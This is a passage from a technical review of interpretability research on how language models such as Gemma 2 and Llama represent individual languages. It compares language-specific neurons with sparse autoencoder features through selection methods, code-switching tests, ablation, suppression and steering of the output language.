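LAPE and $\nu$ both compare several languages, while the method in *LangFIR* (April 2026) uses text in only one. According to the paper, many features are active on all French sentences because they respond to punctuation, spacing or other things found in any text. To find these features, the method generates sequences of random tokens from the model's vocabulary, each about as long as one of the French sentences.

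The method then averages the residual-stream vectors over each sentence or random sequence and passes the average through the SAE. If $S_{\text{lang}}$ is the set of features active on at least a share $\tau$ of the French sentences and $S_{\text{rand}}$ is the set active on at least a share $\tau$ of the random sequences, the French features are

$$S_{\text{spec}} = S_{\text{lang}} \setminus S_{\text{rand}}$$

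The main analysis used 100 sentences per language and $\tau = 1$, so a feature had to be active on every sentence. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all features active on the target language were also active on random tokens. Typically fewer than five features per language remained. This number was stable with about 100 or more sentences and for $\tau \geq 0.8$.

This count is compatible with the much larger total of 540 features, which covers 15 languages and 16 layers and so comes to about two features per language in each layer. The agreement on the order of magnitude is mildly reassuring because the two studies used different models, dictionaries, locations and selection methods.

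Random tokens are an imperfect substitute for other languages. A feature that responds to any grammatical sentence would be active on French and inactive on random tokens, so the filter would keep it. *LangFIR* therefore checked the strongest feature for each of five languages on text in all five. Every feature except the English one was strongly active on its own language and close to zero on the others. But the languages were English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. No two of these are as close as Spanish and Portuguese, so the test was easier than the one that Deng and colleagues' French and Spanish features failed.

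The method also affects which layers appear to have the most language-specific features. *LangFIR* found the most in the earliest and latest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with fewer in between, whereas Andrylie and colleagues found relatively few in the early layers of their model. The early features in *LangFIR* are much weaker than the late ones, so a measure based on strength would give them little weight.

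### A Korean noun in a Spanish sentence

None of these scores shows whether a feature responds to script, vocabulary or context. Deng and colleagues used code-switching, or mixing languages within a text, to separate the effect of a noun from that of its context. They asked GPT-4o to write five short sentences in each of several languages, all ending in a noun, and then replaced the noun with its translation into other languages. For example, an English sentence about a museum visit ended in "galería" instead of "gallery". They measured the language features on the final noun, both with the rest of the sentence before it and on its own.

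In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was only weakly active on French and Korean nouns by themselves. After a Spanish sentence, it became more active on the same nouns, though still less active than on a Spanish noun in the same position, while the French and Korean features became less active on nouns in their own languages. Both effects were stronger in deeper layers. The team reports the same patterns for Japanese and Thai contexts, and for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

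The noun's tokens are the same in both conditions, so vocabulary cannot explain why the Spanish feature became more active. Script cannot explain it either, because the feature also became more active on Korean nouns, which share no letters with Spanish. The feature's activity must therefore depend on the preceding text. This is the clearest evidence so far that a language feature can do more than recognise words, which is mostly what the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model did.

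The noun's own language also matters. A Spanish noun still produced the strongest response, and the Spanish context had a larger effect on French nouns than on Korean ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish are similar languages. But they also share an alphabet, and the experiment does not show which similarity matters. Testing French written in Cyrillic letters, or Korean written in Latin ones, would help separate the two.

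Two other explanations are possible. A noun on its own comes at the start of the text, so part of the fall in the French feature might come from having any text before the noun, in whatever language. The feature might also represent the language the model predicts for the next word. After a Spanish sentence with one Korean word, the next word is still likely to be Spanish, so the context language and the predicted language are the same. Translation would test this second explanation better.

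Andrylie and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token scores. This shows which tokens the direction would favour if no later layer changed it. A French feature in layer 5 favours "France", "Antoine" and "Quebec", along with the Korean and Chinese names for France. One in layer 13 favours "le", "les" and "la". A Korean feature in layer 4 favours "Kim", "Seoul" and "Samsung" in Latin letters, while several in layer 15 favour Korean words. The early features seem to be associated with a country or culture as well as a language, and the late ones are closer to the words that the model will write. However, many of the 540 directions favour tokens with no obvious connection to their language.

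### Language-specific features that also respond to something else

Some of the 540 features respond most strongly to text outside their supposed language. Turkish feature 97688, in layer 10, is active on 64% of Turkish tokens, but its five strongest examples are all Italian sentences, where it activates on verb endings. Its entropy is 2.10, about the same as if it were equally active in eight languages. It passed the SAE-LAPE test because the share of tokens on which it is active is less than half as large in every other language as in Turkish.

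This feature may be responding to grammar. Turkish builds words by adding one suffix after another, so a feature for verb endings or suffixes would be active on far more tokens in Turkish than in most other languages. Under a measure based on frequency, a grammatical feature would then look like a marker of Turkish.

Japanese feature 32154, in layer 8, has an entropy of 1.07, equivalent to activity spread evenly across about three languages. It is active in 991 of the Japanese examples from PAWS-X, but its strongest activations are on pieces of Bulgarian words, especially relative pronouns such as "който" ("who" or "which"). Japanese and Bulgarian are unrelated and use different scripts, so this looks like ordinary polysemanticity. Andrylie and colleagues also found a Vietnamese feature that responds strongly to Romanian place names.

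Two Korean features look odd for a different reason: their automatic labels are too narrow. Both features are active on nearly all Korean text, but GPT-4.1 labelled them as responding to mentions of King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet in several languages. It based each label on the feature's 40 strongest examples. Andrylie and colleagues then tested the label on 100 new examples, half of which activated the feature at various strengths. The label identified only 4% of the activating examples for the feature in layer 10 and 6% for the one in layer 12.

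The King Sejong label probably comes from using parallel text. The eight strongest examples for the layer-12 feature are all translations of two neighbouring sentences in FLORES+, so one unusually strong response can fill the list of top examples with the same content in many languages. The layer-10 feature has an entropy of only 0.16, which makes it one of the cleaner Korean features by frequency. Labels such as "Thailand" for a Thai feature and "Pakistan" for a Hindi one have the same weakness: they identify 8% and 4% of the activating examples.

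Across all 540 features, the labels did better, with a median accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Features with lower entropy tended to have more accurate labels. Still, labels can mislead about how specific a feature is. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing public dictionaries, one feature has the labels "Non-English" and Arabic script. These describe very different ranges of text, and only the feature's activations on many languages could show which label is more accurate.

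These cases show that a dictionary does not remove all mixed responses. They are weak evidence on whether features are more selective than neurons, because that comparison requires applying the same measure to both.

### Comparing features and neurons on other concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, made such a comparison, but language was not among their concepts. They used parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and categories of encyclopaedia entry. Their measure compares the full distribution of a unit's activations for each concept, so unlike LAPE it takes strength into account. If $f_i$ is the distribution for concept $i$ and $M$ is the average of all $k$ distributions, a unit's score is

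$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all.

In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had a higher average score than the model's own units on all five datasets. For news topics, the average was 0.37 for the model's own units, 0.65 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with 65,000. The gap was smallest for emotions, where the scores were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45. SAE features that were highly active for one concept were less likely than the model's own units to be highly active for all the others. For parts of speech, the overlap between the top 80 units for each concept fell from about 38% to 18%.

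Two choices limit what this implies for language. Fereidouni and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, which is a weaker baseline than a neuron inside an MLP block. A unit also gets the maximum score whenever all its activations belong to one concept. A feature that is active on only a few tokens can easily meet that condition by chance, and sparse dictionaries have many such features.

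The results support the general expectation that a dictionary separates concepts better than raw coordinates do. The same measure would work well for languages, especially with gated neurons that are slightly active on everything and strongly active on one language. Applying it to MLP neurons and to features from the same block would compare their selectivity more directly than any of the language studies discussed here.

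### Why English is different

Methods that find clear features for other languages find few or weak ones for English. In *LangFIR*, English has the fewest features of the five languages, and its strongest feature is barely active. English also has the fewest features of the 15 languages in both Gemma 2 models that Andrylie and colleagues studied. Deng and colleagues excluded English after their first experiment because it often behaves differently from other languages.

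One explanation is that the model doesn't cleanly separate English from general concepts. Earlier work on models trained mainly on English found that their middle layers represent meaning in a form close to English, even when the input is in another language. A feature for "dog" would then be active on text about dogs in English, French or Chinese. *LangFIR* offers some support for this, since the features it rejected as common to all languages were slightly more active on English.

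Another explanation is that the dictionary splits English into parts. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found one English feature for conversation and storytelling and another for formal or factual writing. With enough English text, a dictionary can represent English without a single feature that covers all of it, and sparsity pressure discourages such a feature. The conversational feature is more specific to English, with an entropy of 0.72. The formal one has an entropy of 1.90, equivalent to an even spread across nearly seven languages.

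The SAE's design may add to the problem. If most of the training text is English, the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the SAE's reconstruction can represent much of what English tokens have in common. The dictionary would then need features only for departures from this English default.

*LangFIR*'s filter could make English look even weaker than it is. The vocabulary of a model like Llama contains many English words and word fragments, so random token sequences do too. A feature that responds to English words may also be active on these sequences, and the filter would then remove it. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, because English is also unusual in studies that use no random tokens.

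If English features are hard to find because the model itself mixes English with general concepts, English neurons should be hard to find too, but if the cause is the dictionary's training, neurons should be unaffected. Language identification provides a partial test because Andrylie and colleagues ran it with both neurons and features.

### Identifying the language of a text

Andrylie and colleagues used their language-specific features to classify text by language. For each language, they counted how many times its features were active, over all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest total. They did the same with neurons selected by LAPE, and compared both methods with fastText, a small, fast text classifier that does not use a language model's internals. The test text came from WiLI-2018, a language-identification dataset with 500 test passages per language.

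In Llama 3.2 1B, features did slightly worse than fastText, and neurons did badly. In Gemma 2, the difference between features and neurons was much smaller. The last column of this table averages the results that Andrylie and colleagues give for each language other than English:

| Model | Classifier | Accuracy, all 15 languages | English passages identified | Average for the other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
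| Gemma 2 2B | Features | 92.4% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons | 89.8% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Features | 91.7% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | 92.2% | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| None | fastText | 98.3% | 100% | 98.1% |

English accounts for nearly all of the gap between fastText and the classifiers built from neurons or features. With English excluded, the feature classifiers matched fastText in both models, and the neuron classifier matched it in the larger one. Apart from English, the neuron classifier for the 2B model was weakest on Russian, where it identified 80% of passages compared with 99.8% for the feature classifier, and Spanish, where it identified 90% compared with 98%.

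Neurons fail on English too, which suggests that the dictionary is not the only cause. The voting rule is probably part of the cause, because a language with more units has more chances to collect votes, and English has very few units. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature classifier labelled about 560 passages in other languages as Turkish. The 13 languages other than English and Turkish produced too few errors to account for most of these, so at least 430 of the 500 English passages must have been among them. Weak activations of many Turkish features can outvote a handful of English features, even though the two languages are not similar.

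Andrylie and colleagues think that this bias is worse in Gemma because its JumpReLU dictionaries, unlike Llama's TopK ones, do not limit how many features are active at once. A classifier that learned a weight for each feature could correct for the imbalance, so the model and the dictionary may still contain information about English despite the zero for English.

The reason neurons did badly in Llama 3.2 1B is less clear. The comparison did not treat neurons and features equally. LAPE can assign one neuron to several languages, whereas each feature belongs to only one, which should make it harder to distinguish related languages using neurons. LAPE would also select about 1,300 neurons in this model, compared with 540 features. But the Gemma neurons were selected by the same procedure and did much better, so the procedure alone cannot explain the poor result. Model size and differences between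 the Llama and Gemma families may also matter.

Features make errors easier to trace, a practical advantage that accuracy does not measure. For example, the classifier mislabelled one German test passage as Russian. The passage was about the Russian chess player Olga Girja and gave her full name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. German features were active throughout, but Russian features outnumbered them from the middle layers onwards. The most important was feature 56594 in layer 10, which responds to names and was active on Girja's name in both alphabets. The dictionary also had twice as many Russian features as German ones.

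This feature shows that a feature can be independent of script without representing a language. It responded to a Russian name written in Latin letters in a German sentence, so it was not simply detecting Cyrillic. But it was responding to the name's origin, or perhaps to names in general, rather than to the language of the passage.

Language is easy to identify from a model's activations. In *CLaS-Bench*, a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, without any dictionary. A probe can combine thousands of coordinates that are each only slightly informative, so this result does not identify any single unit as a language unit. But because the information was already easy to read from the dictionary's input activations, high accuracy from a set of features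 is weak evidence for the dictionary.

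## What removing a neuron or a feature does to each language

A unit can detect a language well without the model relying on it, as the German-detecting neurons in Pythia showed. To test whether a model relies on a unit, researchers remove the unit's contribution while the model processes text in several languages and measure how much worse it predicts each one. Ideally, removing a French unit would hurt predictions only on French text.

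### Three ways to remove a unit

The simplest method is to set a neuron to zero. The output $m$ of an MLP block is the sum of $h_j w_j$ over its neurons, so zeroing neuron $k$ gives

$$m' = m - h_k w_k$$

This edit is large where the neuron is strongly active and zero where it is inactive. The same edit can be applied to a dictionary feature, with the feature's activation and direction in place of $h_k$ and $w_k$, but it may be too weak. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) studied factual knowledge rather than languages, and found that zeroing features was ineffective and that their activations had to be made negative.

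Another method subtracts a fixed amount of the feature at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, z^{\max} d, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $z^{\max}$ is its highest activation on a reference set of texts, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With $\alpha = -0.2$, the intervention subtracts a fifth of the feature's maximum activation along $d$ at every token, whether or not the feature was active there. Suppressing French this way therefore also changes the model's activations on a Korean sentence.

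Directional ablation removes exactly as much of a direction as each vector contains. If $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, the edit is

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^{\top} x)$$

The product $\hat{d}^{\top} x$ is the component of $x$ along $\hat{d}$, and the edit sets it to zero. Because the formula uses the feature's direction but not its activation, the edit removes everything along that direction, including what other features or the reconstruction error contributed.

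None of these edits affects all of the information about a language. An SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing features cannot change the part the SAE misses, which is the reconstruction error. The paper therefore treats reconstruction quality as a limit on what such experiments can establish. If ablating a French feature has little effect, the model may not rely on that feature, or it may still be using information about French that the SAE missed. Directional ablation removes only the part of the error that lies along $\hat{d}$.

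### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons and represents French, Korean and Spanish as the unit vectors in this table. The last two columns give the share of each vector's squared length that an edit removes.

| Language | Direction | Zeroing neuron 1 | Projecting out French |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 64% | 100% |
| Korean | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 36% | 0% |
| Spanish | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 41% | 64% |

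Zeroing neuron 1 deletes the first coordinate of every vector. This leaves over a third of French in place and damages the other two languages. Zeroing neuron 2 as well would remove the rest of French, but also all of Korean.

Directional ablation does better on Korean because French and Korean are perpendicular: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But Spanish overlaps with French. Its component along French is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.8, so the edit leaves (0, 0, 0.6) and removes 0.8² = 64% of its squared length, more than zeroing neuron 1 did. Ablating a feature can therefore leave an unrelated language intact but still damage a related one.

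Subtracting a fixed amount of the French direction has a different side effect, which is to give a negative French component to vectors that had none. Subtracting 0.2 of it from the Korean vector, for example, gives (−0.76, 0.68, 0), whose component along French is −0.2. Whether this hurts Korean depends on how later layers respond to a negative French component. Squared length is only a rough measure of damage, since a model may depend heavily on a small part of a vector.

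### Zeroing thousands of neurons

The early experiments in large models removed neurons. Tang and colleagues, who introduced LAPE, set the neurons it selected to zero and concluded that a model's proficiency in a language depends mainly on a small subset of its neurons. In Llama 2 70B, LAPE selected 1% of the neurons, which is still about 23,000 across all the languages they studied. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues also found that removing certain neurons sharply reduced performance in some languages.

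These results show that models rely on the selected neurons, but not that each neuron is dedicated to one language. Removing a set of neurons can affect French more than other languages even if every neuron in the set also has another function, because those other functions differ between neurons and each is only slightly impaired. The worked example has too few neurons for this to happen. Comparing thousands of neurons with one or two features therefore tests both how few units a dictionary needs to represent a language and how specific those units are to that language.

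### Removing two features per language

Deng and colleagues used directional ablation on the two highest-scoring features for each language. They edited the residual stream one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss on the target language and on the others. In all three models, the loss rose much more on the target language than on the others. The size of the increase varied considerably from layer to layer.

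Directional ablation removes the component along a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, so inactivity alone can't explain the small effect on other languages. Either the activations for text in those languages had little component along the French direction, or later layers made little use of it.

In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one separately. For Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects in every layer.

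Deng and colleagues describe this as synergy between the features of a language. One plausible mechanism is redundancy. If either feature is enough for later layers to recognise French, removing one does little and removing both does a lot. But a model may also tolerate small disturbances better than large ones, in which case any two edits that both hurt French would show the same pattern. The Japanese result does not help decide between these explanations, because ablating French features had almost no effect on Japanese in any layer, and two effects near zero add up to something near zero.

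Ablating the "French" features also raised the loss on Spanish substantially in some layers. French and Spanish share a top feature in six layers (7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15), so ablating "French" there also removed a top Spanish feature. The Spanish row of the worked example is similar, except that here the overlap is an entire feature.

*LangFIR* repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with features selected by its random-token filter. It used 100 test sentences per language, all separate from those used to select the features. Ablating a layer's top two features for Portuguese, German or Polish substantially raised the loss on text in that language and had a negligible effect on the other languages tested. Ablating Chinese features produced the same pattern, with a weaker effect in late layers, while ablating English features did almost nothing in most layers. The agreement between the two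 studies is encouraging because their selection methods are so different, but both used Llama Scope dictionaries for this model and may have selected many of the same features.

Edits to later layers generally had larger effects, which *LangFIR* takes as evidence that information about language is concentrated there. Another possibility is that later layers repair the damage from early edits. If an edit removes the French direction in layer 5, the later layers still have information about the French words and may identify the language again. An edit near the end leaves few layers that could do this.

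When removing two features, *LangFIR* subtracts their projections one after the other, which removes both directions completely only if they are perpendicular. In the worked example, removing the French direction and then the Spanish direction from the Spanish vector leaves a component of −0.29 along French. The remaining component is negligible when the directions overlap only slightly.

Neither study ablated neurons for comparison, or the difference between average activations on French text and on other text. The experiments are good evidence that a few dictionary directions matter mainly for one language, but a direction found without a dictionary might have been just as specific.

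### Suppressing features and neurons at the same scale

Andrylie and colleagues compared features and neurons directly in Llama 3.2 1B. They subtracted all the features they had classified as specific to one language, using the fixed-amount formula at every token and in every layer, and measured perplexity on FLORES+ test sentences in all 15 languages. They then repeated the test with the neurons that LAPE had selected, replacing $z^{\max} d$ with the neuron's highest activation times its output vector. Both edits are made at the same place, the output of an MLP block.

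With $\alpha = -0.2$, suppressing features mainly raised the perplexity of the target language. Suppressing neurons had a weaker effect that was less confined to the target. Andrylie and colleagues conclude that the features are more monosemantic than the neurons. They found the same trend in Gemma 2, and larger changes at larger scaling factors.

This table shows where the difference comes from, giving the percentage rise in perplexity at $\alpha = -0.1$ for six of the languages. Percentages are fairer than raw changes because the model's normal perplexity ranges from 10 for Hindi to 62 for Turkish.

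| Suppressed language | Features: same language | Features: average of other 14 | Neurons: same language | Neurons: average of other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| French | 14% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Spanish | 73% | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| Hindi | 210% | 35% | 5% | 17% |
| Italian | 317% | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| Portuguese | 1,709% | 16% | 14% | 3% |

For Spanish, Hindi, Italian and Portuguese, suppressing features did more damage to other languages than suppressing neurons did. Features look more selective because suppressing them damages the target language much more. For German, the two methods hardly differ.

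Perplexity exaggerates this contrast because it is the exponential of the loss. If an edit raises the loss by 0.1 on its target language and 0.03 on others, perplexity rises by about 11% and 3%. If a stronger edit raises both losses by 20 times as much, perplexity rises by about 639% and 82%. The ratio between the two increases more than doubles, although the stronger edit is no more selective in terms of loss.

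Converting the results back to loss reduces the advantage of features over neurons but does not remove it. Suppressing Italian features raised the loss on Italian about 30 times as much as on the average other language, compared with about 3 times for Italian neurons. For German, the ratio was about 3 for both features and neurons.

The Hindi neurons are the clearest failure. Suppressing them raised perplexity by 5% on Hindi but by 33% on Turkish and 26% on Vietnamese. Suppressing the Hindi features also did a lot of damage to other languages, including a 65% rise in perplexity on Bulgarian, but it affected Hindi most.

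Suppressing Korean features came closest to affecting only the target language. It raised perplexity by 256% on Korean and by no more than about 7% on any other language. Suppressing Russian features was less selective, raising perplexity by 5% on Russian and 7% on Bulgarian, a closely related language. Similarly, suppressing Spanish features raised perplexity on closely related Portuguese by 24%. But the side effects did not consistently follow relatedness, since suppressing Italian features raised perplexity by only 2% on Spanish and by 17% on Bulgarian.

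As a control, Andrylie and colleagues also suppressed the features shared by all 15 languages. At $\alpha = -0.2$, perplexity rose by between 2% and 8% in every language. This makes it unlikely that suppressing just any set of features would affect mainly one language, so the concentrated effects must depend at least partly on which features the team chose.

### Equal scaling is not equal strength

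Using the same $\alpha$ for features and neurons does not make the two edits equally strong, partly because the number of units differs. The set of neurons was more than twice as large as the set of features but usually had less effect. The number of features is also a poor predictor of the effect. Removing 26 Russian features raised Russian perplexity by 5%, while removing 5 Spanish features raised Spanish perplexity by 73%.

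The size of each unit's edit depends on its maximum activation, which can come from an unusual token or from text in another language. For the Turkish feature that peaks on Italian verb endings, the strength of an edit meant to suppress Turkish depends on Italian text. A fixed fraction of the maximum can also exceed the activation on ordinary tokens. One English feature in the last layer has activations from 0.3 to 16.7, so setting $\alpha = -0.2$ subtracts 3.3 and makes the activation negative on every token where it was below 3.3.

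If Andrylie and colleagues measured a neuron's activation by its gate $\sigma(g_j)$ alone, as they did when selecting neurons, the size of the edit did not depend on the other factor, $u_j$, which can be large, small or negative. When $u_j$ is negative, the neuron already contributes in the direction of $-w_j$, so subtracting more of $w_j$ would strengthen its contribution. Some of the "suppressed" neurons may therefore have been amplified, which might help explain the odd result for Hindi.

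A fairer test would adjust $\alpha$ until both edits damaged the target language equally, then compare the damage to the other languages. Andrylie and colleagues did not do this, but in their results for Gemma 2 2B at $\alpha = -0.1$, the feature and neuron edits happened to raise the target's perplexity by similar amounts for four languages. The figures here are absolute increases in perplexity, not percentages, because each row compares two edits on the same languages.

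| Suppressed language | Features: same language | Features: average of other 14 | Neurons: same language | Neurons: average of other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Russian | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Japanese | 14.5 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| Chinese | 18.9 | 0.4 | 14.2 | 2.7 |

For Japanese and Chinese, features have a large advantage over neurons that has little to do with the strength of the edit. Removing features damaged the target language somewhat more than removing neurons did, but damaged other languages only about a fifth as much, or less, on average. This is probably the study's best evidence that dictionary features are more selective than LAPE neurons. However, it covers only a few languages in one model, and there was almost no difference for German in Llama 3.2 1B, where damage to the target was also closely matched.

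Russian is an exception. Suppressing its features raised perplexity on Bulgarian by 10.4, over three times the increase on Russian. Suppressing the Russian neurons raised perplexity on Bulgarian by only 1.9 but did more harm to unrelated languages, including an increase of 5.6 on Vietnamese. An average over 14 languages can hide such differences. For suppressing Russian in a model with Bulgarian users, the neurons would be the better choice, at least at this setting.

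### Losing French without forgetting it

A rise in perplexity on French text can mean that the model understands French less well, or only that it is less inclined to continue in French. Ignoring words that two languages share, the probability of the next French word $w$ is the probability that the model continues in French at all, times the probability of $w$ given that it does. The loss on that word is then

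$$-\ln P(w) = -\ln P(\text{French}) - \ln P(w \mid \text{French})$$

An edit can raise a model's perplexity on French text without changing how the model ranks French words. If the edit lowers the probability of continuing in French from 95% to 19% and leaves the relative odds of the French words unchanged, the loss rises by ln 5, or about 1.6, and perplexity becomes five times as high. The fourfold rise in Italian perplexity in Llama 3.2 1B could, in principle, have come entirely from a shift of this kind.

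*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether Gemma 3 could still produce, understand and translate a language after features specific to it were suppressed. Ablating a single French feature suppressed French production but preserved comprehension and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such edits change what a model tends to write but leave its knowledge in place.

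The result fits earlier findings on the order of processing. If middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and late layers turn it into words of a particular language, then an edit in a late layer cannot undo comprehension in earlier layers. An edit in an early layer might do more harm, so the result for one feature may not hold for every French feature in the model.

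The paper describes the understanding and production of French as mechanistically decoupled. One feature is weak evidence for that, because the model has other French features and comprehension may depend on several of them, so that losing any single one does little. The case would be stronger with an edit that impaired the model's understanding of French but left it able to write French fluently.

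Andrylie and colleagues also tested suppression on XWinograd, in which a model has to work out which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Guessing gives 50%. Both readings are in the same language, so making that whole language less likely should leave the choice between them mostly unchanged. When the team suppressed features at $\alpha = -0.2$ in layers 3 to 13 only, accuracy barely changed in most cases. It fell from 65% to 60% on French when they suppressed French features, and from 66% to 60% on Portuguese when they suppressed Portuguese features. The French test set is so small that a 5-point drop could easily be chance. The Portuguese drop is about twice the standard error.

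By contrast, suppressing Portuguese features in all 16 layers cut accuracy from 81% to 51% on English and from 64% to 48% on Chinese. Suppressing Japanese features in the same way also reduced English to about chance, but suppressing French features changed almost nothing, even on French. An edit that looks fairly selective by perplexity can therefore still greatly reduce accuracy in languages it was not meant to affect. This is easy to miss on the perplexity heat maps because their colour scale runs up to 1,000, so a rise in English perplexity from 40 to 80 would barely show.

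The two experiments also differ in how much they change. The Gemma 3 study ablated one feature, while Andrylie and colleagues pushed many features in the same direction at every token and in every layer. Small edits to a few French features may only make the model less likely to write in French, without removing its knowledge of the language, while large edits may damage the model in general rather than its French in particular.

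Evidence about neurons is more limited. The XWinograd experiment did not include the LAPE neurons. Andrylie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mondal and colleagues as showing that language-specific neurons can affect perplexity without necessarily reducing task performance. This is similar to the result for features in the middle layers. But measuring perplexity and task performance is not the same as testing production, comprehension and translation separately. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* also leaves open whether edits to neurons are shallow in the same way.

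The German neuron in Pythia suggests that the answer could vary. Because it acted both directly and through later neurons, ablating it probably affected both terms of the equation above, how likely the model was to continue in German and how well it chose among German words. Pythia is much smaller than Gemma 3, so the contrast may reflect differences between the models more than differences between neurons and features. To separate these explanations, researchers could suppress French neurons and French features in one model until each cut French output by the same amount, then compare how well the model still understood French.

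## Switching the output language with neurons or with a single feature

Ablation tests whether a model needs a unit to handle French, while steering tests whether the unit can make the model write French instead of English. The usual measure of steering is language accuracy, the share of outputs that a classifier such as fastText assigns to the target language. The classifier can label a string of disconnected French words as French, so most studies also score text quality.

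### Holding two thousand neurons at their usual values

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, developed a way to steer with neurons. For German, it works as follows:

1. Collect 500 texts in each of six languages and record every neuron's average value over each text.
2. Score each neuron by how well this value picks out the German texts. The score, average precision, is 1 if the neuron is higher on every German text than on any other text. It is about 0.17 for a neuron unrelated to language, because a sixth of the texts are German.
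3. Select the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. A neuron that reliably drops on German text is as informative as one that rises.
4. While the model writes, hold each selected neuron at its median value on German text.

In a model without gates, holding neuron $j$ at its usual German value $\bar{h}_j$ changes the MLP block's output by $(\bar{h}_j - h_j)\,w_j$. The edit is larger the further the neuron's activation $h_j$ is from $\bar{h}_j$, and zero when the two are equal.

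Kojima and colleagues use the word "neuron" more broadly than most. They count 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, or 42,496 per layer, which equals the number of outputs from all the weight matrices in a layer, including those in the attention block. About half of these outputs feed the MLP block's hidden layer.

The selected neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers, and different languages had largely different sets. In a 564-million-parameter version of XGLM, any two languages shared between 21 and 93 of the 2,000 neurons selected for each. This overlap is less than 5%, but it is more than the 18 or so neurons that two random sets of that size would share.

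With no prompt, holding the neurons at fixed values raised average language accuracy from 9% to 88% in that model and from 12% to 93% in a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. In Llama 2 7B, it rose only from 15% to 36%. Both groups of neurons mattered. BLOOM produced Chinese 1% of the time when only the top 1,000 Chinese neurons were held, and 89% of the time when only the bottom 1,000 were. Using many more than 10,000 neurons per group made the text degenerate.

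The team then asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming one, so that only the neurons could determine the choice. In Llama 2 7B, average accuracy over five languages rose from about 1% to 67%. Translation quality also improved. For French, the BLEU score, which measures overlap in word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 to 21.5. The smaller models often switched language without translating, and XGLM tended to write just the word "Deutsch".

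Holding neurons fixed can reduce output quality even when the model already answers in the requested language. When the prompt named German, Llama 2 answered in German 96% of the time without intervention. Holding the German neurons fixed raised this to 99% but cut BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4.

### Adding one feature

Steering with a feature is simpler. It adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream at one layer, at every token:

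$$x' = x + \alpha\, d$$

Unlike the neuron edit, this one stays the same size however strongly the model already represents the target language.

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope's dictionaries. They compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. In each layer, they kept the three features whose activations differed most and set $\alpha$ to the size of the difference. They then had the models continue 500 English prompts, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", and reported results for the best of the three features.

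The success rate is given as up to 90% in the abstract, but the paper's results for the best features in Gemma 2 9B range from 85% for French to 98% for Chinese. Layers 29 to 36 of 42 worked best for Spanish and French. Results for Chinese and Japanese varied more but were also good at similar depths. Early layers had little effect.

To check that the text stayed on topic, Chou and colleagues used LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever their language. The similarity between the prompt and the steered continuation averaged between 0.40 and 0.51, with any output in the wrong language scored as zero. Two separate English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.46, and Chou and colleagues take the closeness of these scores as a sign that steering can preserve meaning. This is weak evidence, because the steered scores measure similarity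 between a prompt and its continuation, while the 0.46 measures similarity between two continuations.

Steering compares less favourably with prompting. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B, prompted with "Please generate in" and the target language, complied only 36% to 79% of the time. If its failures also scored zero, dividing each similarity by the language accuracy gives the average similarity for outputs in the right language, which is 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting and 0.46 to 0.52 for steering. Some of that gap may be artificial, since a chat model that just translated the prompt would score very well.

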